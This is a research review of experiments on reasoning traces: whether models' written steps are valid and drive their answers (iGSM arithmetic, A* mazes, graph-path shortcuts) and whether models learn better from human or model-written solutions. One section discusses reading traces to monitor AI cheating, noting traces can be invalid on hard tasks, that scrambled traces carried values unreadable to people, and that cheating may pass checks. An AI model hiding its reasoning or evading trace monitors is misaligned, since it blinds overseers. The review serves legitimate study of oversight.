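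The biology is nonsense, but the structure is exact. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. In shortened form, the reference trace is:

> Ilea per manatee: w = 18
> Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
> Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
> Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 16
> Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 14

The walruses are a distraction. The last two quantities aren't in the problem, so the solver has to infer them from how marshes contain animals and animals contain organs. This problem takes five operations, and the generator can produce problems of any length.

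The generator determines which quantities each step needs, so a program can check that a trace defines every symbol before using it, uses the right inputs in each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity to be found. A trace with A + w instead of Q + w in the fourth step would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million freshly generated problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and computed only what the question needed. They then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each length.

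| Operations | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid trace | Invalid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

At the longest length used in training, the answer and the trace were both correct almost every time. At longer lengths, both became less accurate, but the traces got worse faster. Doubling the training time hardly changed the result at 23 operations.

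A wrong step can still lead to a right answer. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 of these the checker could not parse the trace, for instance because of an undefined symbol. None contained an arithmetic mistake. Another 377 used the wrong input somewhere. In one example the problem called for 7 more than an owl's organs, and the model added 7 to the owl's cells. Both numbers were zero, so the result was the same.

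In 353 of the 377 cases, either the faulty step gave the right value anyway or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, where a model that always answers zero would score about 15%. Fewer faulty traces would end in a correct answer if the problems used ordinary arithmetic with few zeros, so 31.6% is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of mathematics.

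On these long problems, a valid trace looks like good evidence of a correct answer, but the reverse is much weaker. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces led to correct answers, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. Most of the valid traces that led to wrong answers probably reflect a gap in the checker, which does not detect when a step multiplies the right quantities in the wrong pairs. That gap accounted for 124 of the 132 such cases at 20 operations.

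The later study also did not replicate Ye and colleagues' result. At 23 operations, 39.7% of its model's solutions had both a correct answer and a valid trace, compared with 76.8% in the original. A second run of the same recipe scored about ten points lower on answers than the main run, and the researchers treat differences of that size as noise. A model that generalised as well as the original might show a smaller gap between answers and traces.

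### Training on the wrong traces

If the model gets its answers by following the steps, damaging the steps in the training data should lower its accuracy. The researchers trained further models, some on traces from other problems and others on traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences were randomly shuffled. They trained a last model to give only the answer.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
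|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces could correctly report how many bones a shark has after a trace about canned peas and broth. Its 81.7% in the first column is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly half of those problems need four operations or fewer, which the network can do without writing anything down. The model with no trace did slightly better, so the irrelevant trace neither helped nor taught the model anything. On problems of exactly 15 operations, the model with swapped traces scored not far above the 15% it could get by always answering zero.

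The scrambled traces improved accuracy even though no trace from these models passed the checker. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, three times the score without a trace. In one output, the readable sentences took the values 13 and 22 from the scrambled text and continued correctly to the answer. In another, the model took 5 from the scrambled text where it needed 19, which led to a wrong answer. The model seems to have stored intermediate values in the scrambled text in a form that it could use but a person could not read. These are single examples rather than controlled changes to a step, but they are a reason not to assume that an invalid trace has no effect on the answer.

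### Does the model choose which steps to write?

Ye and colleagues argued that their models planned, partly because the models wrote almost no unnecessary steps, as if they had worked out in advance which quantities the question required. But the training traces had no unnecessary steps either.

To separate planning from imitation, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. The share was 74% when a tenth of the training traces were minimal, so the standard model's brevity came largely from its training data. The padded traces did no clear harm to accuracy on the longest problems. At 23 operations, the model trained on them answered 68.7% correctly, against 58.0% for the standard one.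 Practice at writing longer traces may have helped, though the gap is barely larger than the noise between runs.

Another test kept the standard model and changed the question. In training, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain of calculations, on which nothing else depends. A model could therefore appear to choose only the necessary steps when it was just calculating towards the end of the chain. When the researchers asked about some other quantity in the same text, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems with more irrelevant sentences. Almost all the extra steps belonged to the original chain. In the manatee problem, a model asked only about salivary glands would tend to go on to calculate the organs, but not the walruses.

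The model's habit of running to the end of the chain is clearly left over from training. But even in the larger problems, about 90% of the correct solutions to re-asked questions had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually adapted to a kind of question it had never seen. The test therefore undermines the claim that short solutions prove planning, but it doesn't show that the model cannot select what it needs.

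### Imitating a search algorithm

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had earlier asked similar questions about mazes. The task is to find a path from start to goal on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it discovers, A* records the number of steps from the start, g, and an estimate of the distance to the goal, h. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest value of

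$$f = g + h$$

closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list of open cells. When it closes the goal, it reads off the path.

The researchers had the algorithm print a line for each operation. For example, "create 3 4 c2 c5" adds the cell at column 3, row 4, which is two steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal. A matching "close" line records that the search has moved on from that cell. The path follows the trace.

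A validator replays the model's trace and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the trace if the search enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the last closed one, closes a cell that is not open, or never closes the goal. It also rejects the trace if it leads to a different path from the one the model then gives. It has no error type for closing cells in a different order from A*, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily an exact run of A*.

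The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. One trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls, a style taken from Searchformer, an earlier transformer that imitated A*. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new mazes of its own type, and 97.7% of those solutions had valid traces. The Searchformer-style model's figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. The Wilson model solved no grids with loops, although A* handles them just as well as mazes without loops.

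In a separate test of length, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed slightly longer traces, of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and about half of those solutions had valid traces. Validity fell along with accuracy, as it did in iGSM.

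Trace length did not indicate a working search either. On its own type of maze, the Wilson model wrote longer traces where A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On Searchformer-style grids, the correlation was 0.02. In a related experiment, the model solved five of 100 trivial cases with start and goal in open space, and it often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, a model that fails to stop at the right point on an easy case has not learned the search.

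### Irrelevant traces and rewards for the right path

When Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on Wilson mazes, the model trained with only the final paths solved 10.0% of new mazes, the one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained with traces swapped in from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%. On Searchformer-style grids, the model trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%, against 56.2% for the model trained with correct traces, and a second training run from different starting weights showed the same pattern. The models trained with swapped traces produced no valid traces.

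Mixing swapped traces with correct ones lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The researchers infer that the consistency of training traces matters more than their correctness.

They then trained the models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own attempts and is rewarded when an automatic check accepts the answer. They used GRPO, an on-policy method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

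The Searchformer-style model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but over the same training the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all mazes for which it produced both a correct path and a valid trace therefore fell from about 46% to about 39%.

The Wilson model did not follow this pattern. It improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. Rewarding the answer therefore doesn't necessarily damage the trace, but it does little to protect it. The Wilson model with swapped traces reached 99.5%, still without writing a valid trace. These results are a useful check on the argument about distribution mismatch, because they show that practice on a model's own prefixes can improve answers while making the written procedure worse.

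### Why the two tasks disagree

An irrelevant trace raised accuracy by 73 points in Wilson mazes but was slightly worse than no trace in iGSM. Swapping alone cannot explain both results, so some difference between the tasks must matter.

The explanation given in the iGSM study is that the two tasks become harder in different ways. New types of maze change the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas longer iGSM problems require more calculations in sequence, each depending on the one before. A network can do only so much sequential work before it has to write down a result, and an irrelevant trace leaves no place for these intermediate results. This explains why the swapped iGSM model collapses on longer problems, but not why swapped traces help so much in mazes of a familiar type.

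Extra tokens may help simply by letting the network do more computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as written steps on a task that can be done in parallel, but did not replace steps that depend on one another. If finding a path through a maze is partly a parallel task, swapped traces might work as filler, but neither study tested this.

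The effect of swapped traces in mazes may also depend on starting from random weights. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences. The table gives the share of mazes the model solved. Depth-first mazes have no loops and many long corridors, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
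|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the model with swapped traces did much better than the untrained model. But it did no better than the model trained on paths alone, except for a negligible gain on the Searchformer-style grids. Correct traces clearly helped on the depth-first mazes, and every correct solution to a loop-free maze came with a valid trace. This is much closer to the iGSM result than to the result for models trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen mazes in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format, which would explain the high score without traces.

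Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), however, describe in *Position* a study in which their group fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question answering. Every training example had a correct final answer, but models trained on incorrect traces gave better answers than models trained on correct ones. So the benefit of a correct trace varies with the task and the model, and it is probably largest where a problem requires a long chain of dependent steps.

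### What these experiments leave out

The iGSM and maze models began with random weights, so they had no distribution of their own from which an expert's trace could differ. The gap between answers and valid traces still appeared, so a mismatch between the author's style and the student's cannot be its only cause. For the same reason, the gap in these models is not evidence that mismatch does harm.

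The experiments also did not compare sources of traces. Programs generated all the valid traces, and nobody trained a matching model on its own correct traces. The maze study did use the models' own attempts in reinforcement learning, but only after training the models on A* traces. It is still unknown whether the models would have learned the search better from self-written traces.

The main limitation is that the researchers measured only what the models wrote. They did not look inside the networks or systematically alter a step to see whether the answer changed accordingly. A model may run a sound procedure internally and describe it badly, which is why *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* makes no claim about whether the traces are faithful. In that study, the models with valid or nearly valid traces were also the ones that coped with longer problems, so it would be wrong to conclude that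 the content of a trace is unimportant. The two papers are also less independent than they might seem, because Subbarao Kambhampati and Vardhan Palod worked on both.

### A shortcut through the correct prefix

How can a model learn to predict every step of a correct solution and still miss the method? Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found one way, which results from teacher forcing. Their task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length spread out from a start node. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example:

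> Connections: 9→4, 5→8, 2→7, 3→9, 5→3, 8→2
> Start: 5. Goal: 4
> Path: 5, 3, 9, 4

The only hard choice is the first one, between 3 and 8, because the model has to trace the path backwards from 4 to 9 to 3. After that, each node has a single outgoing connection, so the model can look up the next node.

Under teacher forcing, the correct 3 is already in the prefix when the model learns to predict 9, so the model can fit 9 and 4 by looking up connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has found this shortcut, it can learn the backward search only from predicting the first node.

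A single token provides little training signal for learning the backward search. If the search takes $l$ steps and the model has to find the right operation for each among $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidates, there are $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ combinations. A combination with one wrong operation generally gives a wrong first node, just as a completely wrong one does, so getting more of the operations right doesn't lower the loss until all of them are right.

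The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about 49% of the time with two arms and 19 to 20% with five, which is what they would get by choosing an arm at random.

To confirm the cause, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed a randomly chosen neighbour of the start in the prefix and let the model continue. On nearly all the graphs it could fit in training, the model followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Altering a step can therefore be a misleading test of whether a model has learned a procedure, since this model's output changed exactly as the altered step required even though the model had not learned to find a path.

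This failure happens at the first choice, which distinguishes it from compounding error. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed even paths of length 40 with high accuracy. Models trained to write the path from goal to start, which removes the difficult choice, solved the task almost perfectly. The researchers also tried replacing the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so that the models had nothing to look up. With this method, GPT-2 solved at least 97% of the graphs in four of the six configurations and none in the other two. Of the models trained from scratch, only one small transformer learned the task this way, and only on the simplest graphs.

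Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the problem extends to other tasks that require planning, such as writing a story with a twist, though they did not test this. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the claim is far too broad. Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs of only nine nodes, then found several small changes that made the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. One change listed each arm's connections in order while still mixing the arms together, and another hid or replaced some tokens of the correct path during training.

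According to Frydenlund, the model needs training that exposes smaller parts of the backward search so that it can learn them separately, and blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. His tests used very small models and graphs, and success declined as the graphs grew. The results refute the idea that next-token training cannot teach this kind of planning, but not the narrower point that, with some arrangements of the data, a model can fit a correct solution without learning the decision behind it.

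Human solutions often have this arrangement. A mathematician may search for a clever substitution before writing anything, then begin the solution with it and continue with routine algebra. A student can learn to derive the routine lines from the lines above them without learning how to find the substitution. Writing out the search first would help, and A* traces do this before giving the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such intermediate steps can make a task learnable. Their graphs are difficult because the model has to choose before it has written any of these steps.

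The same shortcut is available whether the program or the model writes the trace. Each graph has only one correct path, so a correct solution sampled from the model would match the program's token for token, and SFT on it would allow the same easy lookups. Self-written traces can avoid the problem only if they contain something the expert left out, such as the search itself.

### Reading traces to oversee a model

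Developers and safety researchers increasingly read a model's trace to find out why it acted as it did or to catch it cheating. The iGSM results matter to them even though the study involved no attempt to deceive. On problems with 15 operations, invalid traces were rare and did little harm. On problems with 23, almost a third of the correct answers had an invalid trace, and about half of those traces contained no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. The researchers conclude that people who have found a model's traces reliable on familiar tasks should not assume the traces will be reliable on harder ones.

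They do not reject monitoring, and they cite a finding by Scott Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they cannot do without written reasoning. But they caution that a model may need its trace and still write a wrong derivation, as the scrambled traces show in an extreme form.

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning that a user can interpret, and to base trust on checking the solution. In one of their group's experiments, people judged answers they could not verify themselves. Seeing the trace or a summary of it made them more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

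Their advice seems sound where a reliable checker exists, as it does for mazes. It is less useful for detecting cheating, because the cheating may be what made the solution pass the check. A trace can reveal a plan to cheat even if it is full of mistakes, so step-by-step validity is not quite the property needed for this purpose. Neither the iGSM study nor the maze study measured how well a monitor detects misconduct. Before relying on traces to detect it, a developer would have to plant known misconduct in tasks as hard as the real ones and count how often the traces reveal it.

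## Human-written against model-written traces in small models

Unlike the iGSM and maze models, a pretrained model already has habits when fine-tuning begins, so researchers can ask whether it learns more from correct solutions written by a person or by another model. They have mostly tested this on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

In an early comparison from 2024, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on 1,000 training problems from each of several datasets, once with the human solutions and once with GPT-4's answers. Before training, Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K test problems. Human solutions raised this to 43.4% and GPT-4's answers to 59.7%. On algebra problems from MATH, the three figures were 18.5%, 20.6% and 30.2%. Llama-2 gained less, reaching 36.4% on GSM8K with human solutions and 42.8% with GPT-4's.

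Training on human solutions could also lower performance outside the subject they covered. After training on human algebra solutions, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4%, whereas training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%.

Ren and colleagues attributed the difference to familiarity, because the model-written answers had lower perplexity under the student. But GPT-4 was also far better at mathematics than either student, and its answers included more explanation. Chandra and colleagues tried to separate familiarity from correctness by testing whether a familiar trace with a wrong answer could improve a student more than an unfamiliar one with a right answer.

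### A larger model's right and wrong answers

The student models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all base models. The main source of the model-written traces was Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger, instruction-tuned Gemma model. It generated 64 solutions to each training problem, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. For each problem that had both right and wrong solutions, the researchers picked one of each at random.

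For MATH, this produced 5,809 traces with right answers and 6,076 with wrong ones, to compare with 7,500 human solutions. The GSM8K sets had only 594 traces each because the large model rarely got those problems wrong. For MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, each set had 354 programs. Countdown has no human solutions, so its comparison was only between right and wrong model traces, with 7,131 of each.

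Many of the traces with wrong answers are mostly right. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then loses half of one bag when it tears. The wrong trace has the correct amounts for a full bag, 6 kilos, and for the torn bag, 3 kilos. But it then uses 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the untouched bags, giving a total of 12 instead of 21. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces by the large Gemma model and judged that six had only minor problems.

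The table gives the highest test accuracy that each student reached. "Four-shot" means that the untrained model saw four worked examples in its prompt.

| Student and test | Untrained | Four-shot | Human traces | Wrong model traces | Right model traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 12% | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | – | – | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13% | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
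| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 53% | 35% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 9% | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4% | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | – | – | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | – | – | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | – | – | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 0% | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
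| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0% | 16% | – | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0% | 9% | – | 18% | 34% |

Gemma-2-2B and Llama scored no higher on MATH after training on 7,500 human solutions than with four examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, training on traces that all ended in a wrong answer beat training on correct human solutions by 11 points for Gemma and 20 for Llama. These differences are too large to be chance on a test of 1,319 problems. Gemma also scored two points higher after training on wrong traces than on right ones, but that difference could easily be chance.

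Qwen is the exception, because its scores on both mathematics tests hardly changed whoever wrote the traces. On MATH, it even scored slightly higher after training on human solutions than on the large Gemma model's. Chandra and colleagues suggest that Qwen had little left to learn from such problems. They also trained Qwen and Llama with a learning rate one-twentieth of Gemma's, so the training may not have changed Qwen much. In programming, where Qwen had more to learn, it scored 17 to 19 points lower after training on human solutions than on model-written ones.

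Some of the smaller gaps in the table are less certain than they look. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test itself, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Llama's best score with wrong MATH traces was 23%, but in the averages that the paper lists beside the maxima, these traces score 15% and the human ones 17%. The main result for Gemma-2-2B is firmer. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the model averaged 16.2% with human traces, 18.3% with wrong model traces and 22.3% with right ones. The order also held for almost every combination of batch size and learning rate they tried. However, the lead of right model traces over human ones ranged from two to six points, and the headline figures come from the combination with the widest gap.

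All these scores measure only whether the final answers were correct. Nobody checked whether the students' own traces became more or less valid, so a student that scored poorly after training on human solutions may have learned the human method badly or hardly used it.

### How much does nearness explain?

Chandra and colleagues favor the explanation that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write. Others reason similarly. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, for example, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) warn that training directly on oracle solutions may produce superficial imitation, especially in smaller models.

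Gemma-2-2B's loss at the start of training fits this account, since it was higher on the human MATH solutions than on any model-written set. An experiment that changed only the wording of the human solutions provides better evidence. The researchers asked the large Gemma model to rewrite each human solution in its own style, following the same logical steps. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH after training on the rewrites, compared with 17% after training on the originals. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% with the rewrites and 30% with the originals, and it scored 34% when trained on the large model's own correct solutions.

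On MBPP, rewording the human programs raised Qwen's score from 28% to 46%. The solutions are code with no written reasoning, and the rewording instructions required the logic to stay the same. The 18-point gain is therefore hard to explain except by the way the code was written.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Rewording lowered the perplexity of the human solutions only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of 0.03 in loss per token, or about a tenth of the gap between human and model text at the start of training. If lower perplexity caused the improvement, such a small drop should have brought a small gain, but the 9B model gained more from the rewording than from replacing the human solutions altogether. The rewording may have helped in other ways. In the example printed in the paper, the reworded solution names the formula for the area of a circle and, unlike the human version,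 ends with the answer sentence that the test prompt requires.

Two other results show that nearness is not enough. Chandra and colleagues asked the large Gemma model for solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gives 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed solutions like this into the correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

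| Training text for Gemma-2-2B | Loss at the start | Best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model, 25% fully flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| Model, 50% fully flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| Model, 75% fully flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| Model, all fully flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

The student's average loss was about the same on the fully flawed solutions as on the correct ones, yet training on the flawed ones left it worse than no training at all. Nonsense about lemons has a low loss because most of its tokens are ordinary mathematical prose. Average loss therefore depends mainly on how a solution is phrased and hardly depends on whether it makes sense.

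Results on Countdown support the same conclusion. The same model wrote the right and wrong traces, and the researchers kept only those wrong traces that obeyed the rules of the game. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% when trained on right traces and 16% when trained on wrong ones. A wrong Countdown trace fails to find a combination that reaches the target, which is the whole task, whereas a wrong grade-school solution may still contain three good steps out of four. Wrong answers seem to be harmless only when most of the reasoning before them is sound.

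Ren and colleagues' data allow a more direct check, because they made several versions of the same solutions and measured the perplexity of each. For one set, they took the higher-perplexity version of each answer that GPT-4 had paraphrased. For others, GPT-4 reworded the human solutions, or expanded them step by step while keeping as much of the human wording as it could. The figures below are for Mistral-7B.

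| Training text | Perplexity, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Perplexity, algebra | Accuracy, algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | 4.54 | 43.4% | 5.83 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 2.35 | 59.7% | 2.20 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4's answer, more surprising version | 5.58 | 54.7% | 4.66 | 23.1% |
| Human solution in GPT-4's words | 4.77 | 47.1% | 3.51 | 31.0% |
| Human solution expanded, wording kept | 2.67 | 49.9% | 2.65 | 21.0% |

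Accuracy fell by five to seven points when GPT-4's answers were replaced with versions whose wording was less predictable, which supports the familiarity account. But on GSM8K, these versions had a higher perplexity than the human solutions, and training on them still gave accuracy 11 points higher. On algebra, the expanded human solutions had a much lower perplexity than the originals, but training on them was hardly any better. The reworded human solutions had a higher perplexity than the expanded ones, yet training on them closed the whole gap to GPT-4's answers.

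Familiar wording therefore helps, but average perplexity does not identify the best training text. In a small experiment, the blog post *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt* compared GSM8K solutions that one model had written in several styles. One style was a strict form with a numbered label for every fact and calculation, which was very predictable and so had a low training loss. Yet a student with half a billion parameters scored 33.3% after training on it, the same as before training, compared with 49.7% after training on plain solutions. Solutions that restated the problem and checked the answer at the end did slightly worse than plain ones for this student (47.3%) but slightly better for one with 3 billion parameters (87.7% against 85.3%). Each figure comes from a single run, so these small differences may be noise. The labelled form's shortfall is much larger, and it is a reason for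 caution about training on the output of a program.

The dataset's creators inserted calculator marks into GSM8K's human solutions, repeating each calculation inside double angle brackets just before its result. These marks make the solutions look stranger than ordinary human writing. Ren's and Chandra's teams both print sample human solutions that contain them. If the marks stayed in the training text, some of the deficit from training on human solutions to GSM8K is due to the marks rather than to the people who wrote the solutions.

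### The student's own solutions

If the nearness of traces to the student's own output were decisive, the student would learn best from its own traces. The large Gemma model's traces were nearer to Gemma-2-2B's output than human ones, but they were not on-policy and came from a much more capable model. Chandra and colleagues also trained some students on their own correct samples. Gemma-2-2B then scored 19% on MATH, between its scores after training on human solutions and on the larger model's. Llama scored 23%, about the same as with the larger model's traces.

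This comparison was not quite fair to the students, because they could only supply solutions to problems they had solved. Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 1,295 problems, presumably the easier ones, against 5,809 for the larger model. Ren and colleagues found something similar with Mistral, which scored 44.9% on GSM8K after training on its own correct solutions, barely more than with human solutions and much less than with GPT-4's. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored about nine points lower with its own samples than with human explanations. The researchers read these samples and found that many reached the right answer without sound reasoning.

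In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four training sets that covered the same problems. They let Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try 100,000 problems eight times each and kept the roughly 34,000 it solved at least once. The first set contained Qwen's own solutions, lightly cleaned, and the second contained the same solutions after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had repaired them. The third contained the reference solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and school problems, and the fourth contained new solutions by GPT-5.2. The NuminaMath solutions are the closest thing to human text in this study, although models wrote or reformatted many of them.

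The researchers trained with ordinary SFT and also with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training text | Perplexity | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own solutions | 1.52 | 22.7% | 37.1% |
| Own solutions repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| NuminaMath reference solutions | 1.89 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.2's solutions | 2.69 | 23.3% | 30.0% |

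With DFT, accuracy falls as perplexity rises, as the nearness account predicts. Qian and colleagues regard the agreement between DFT and SFT as evidence that the cause lies in the data, but the two methods rank GPT-5.2's solutions differently. Those solutions were the farthest from the student and came last with DFT. With SFT they came first, though by a margin too small to matter.

DFT itself probably explains part of this. It multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives that token, so the student learns little from unlikely tokens and the method favours familiar text. In the terse solution to the pen problem, the unexpected minus sign accounts for about half of the SFT loss but would account for only about a ninth under DFT. DFT also gave the best results here for every source, so a developer who uses it has good reason to prefer the student's own solutions.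 For ordinary SFT, though, the relevant scores are in the left-hand column, and they don't follow perplexity.

The reference solutions did worst under SFT, even though their perplexity was almost the same as that of the repaired solutions and far below that of the GPT-5.2 solutions. Distance from the model's distribution alone therefore does not explain their poor performance.

Training on text similar to what the model would write itself can also be a disadvantage if the text contains nothing new. In a test described in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), Mistral-7B reached 22.3% on MATH after fine-tuning on an existing set of model-written solutions. A fresh copy of the same base model, trained on solutions written by the fine-tuned model, reached only 20.6%. The paper concludes that the solutions also have to be varied and of good quality.

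### Length and detail

Human solutions in these datasets are short, so a model trained on them writes less. When it skips a written step, it has to do the calculation within a single token. This could explain much of the poor results from training on human solutions, even if their style has no effect.

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) measured both length and accuracy after fine-tuning five models on human MATH solutions.

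| Student | Tokens per solution, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 → 234 | 44.4% → 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 605 → 219 | 56.8% → 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 551 → 273 | 69.8% → 49.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 376 → 240 | 24.0% → 21.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 357 → 251 | 37.0% → 33.8% |

All five models got worse, and the three whose solutions shrank by half or more lost the most. Training them on their own solutions, written after seeing short examples, shortened their output by about 12% and left average accuracy about the same. Because this reduction was much smaller, the comparison cannot show whether accuracy would have held if training on their own solutions had halved their output. The results for the two Qwen models do show that human solutions can make a strong student worse, even though Chandra and colleagues' Qwen model did not get worse.

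Adding detail does not reliably help, however. Ren and colleagues told GPT-4 to expand the human algebra solutions from an average of 163 tokens to 484, and Mistral's accuracy rose only from 20.6% to 22.3%. GPT-4's own answers were shorter, at 329 tokens, and gave 30.2%. When GPT-4 was told to solve the problems step by step, its solutions grew to 452 tokens and Mistral's accuracy dropped to 23.9%. The reworded human solutions, at 267 tokens, gave the highest accuracy. Length alone therefore did not explain the difference between human and model text for Mistral.

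The comparison that comes closest to matching human and model traces for length uses a larger model. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) recruited former mathematics competitors to solve 50 problems while writing down their thinking in great detail. Their solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens, many times the length of a textbook answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions, and separately on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long exploratory traces. They tested the fine-tuned models on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

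| Training text | Average tokens | Single attempt correct | Majority of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| QwQ, right answers | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

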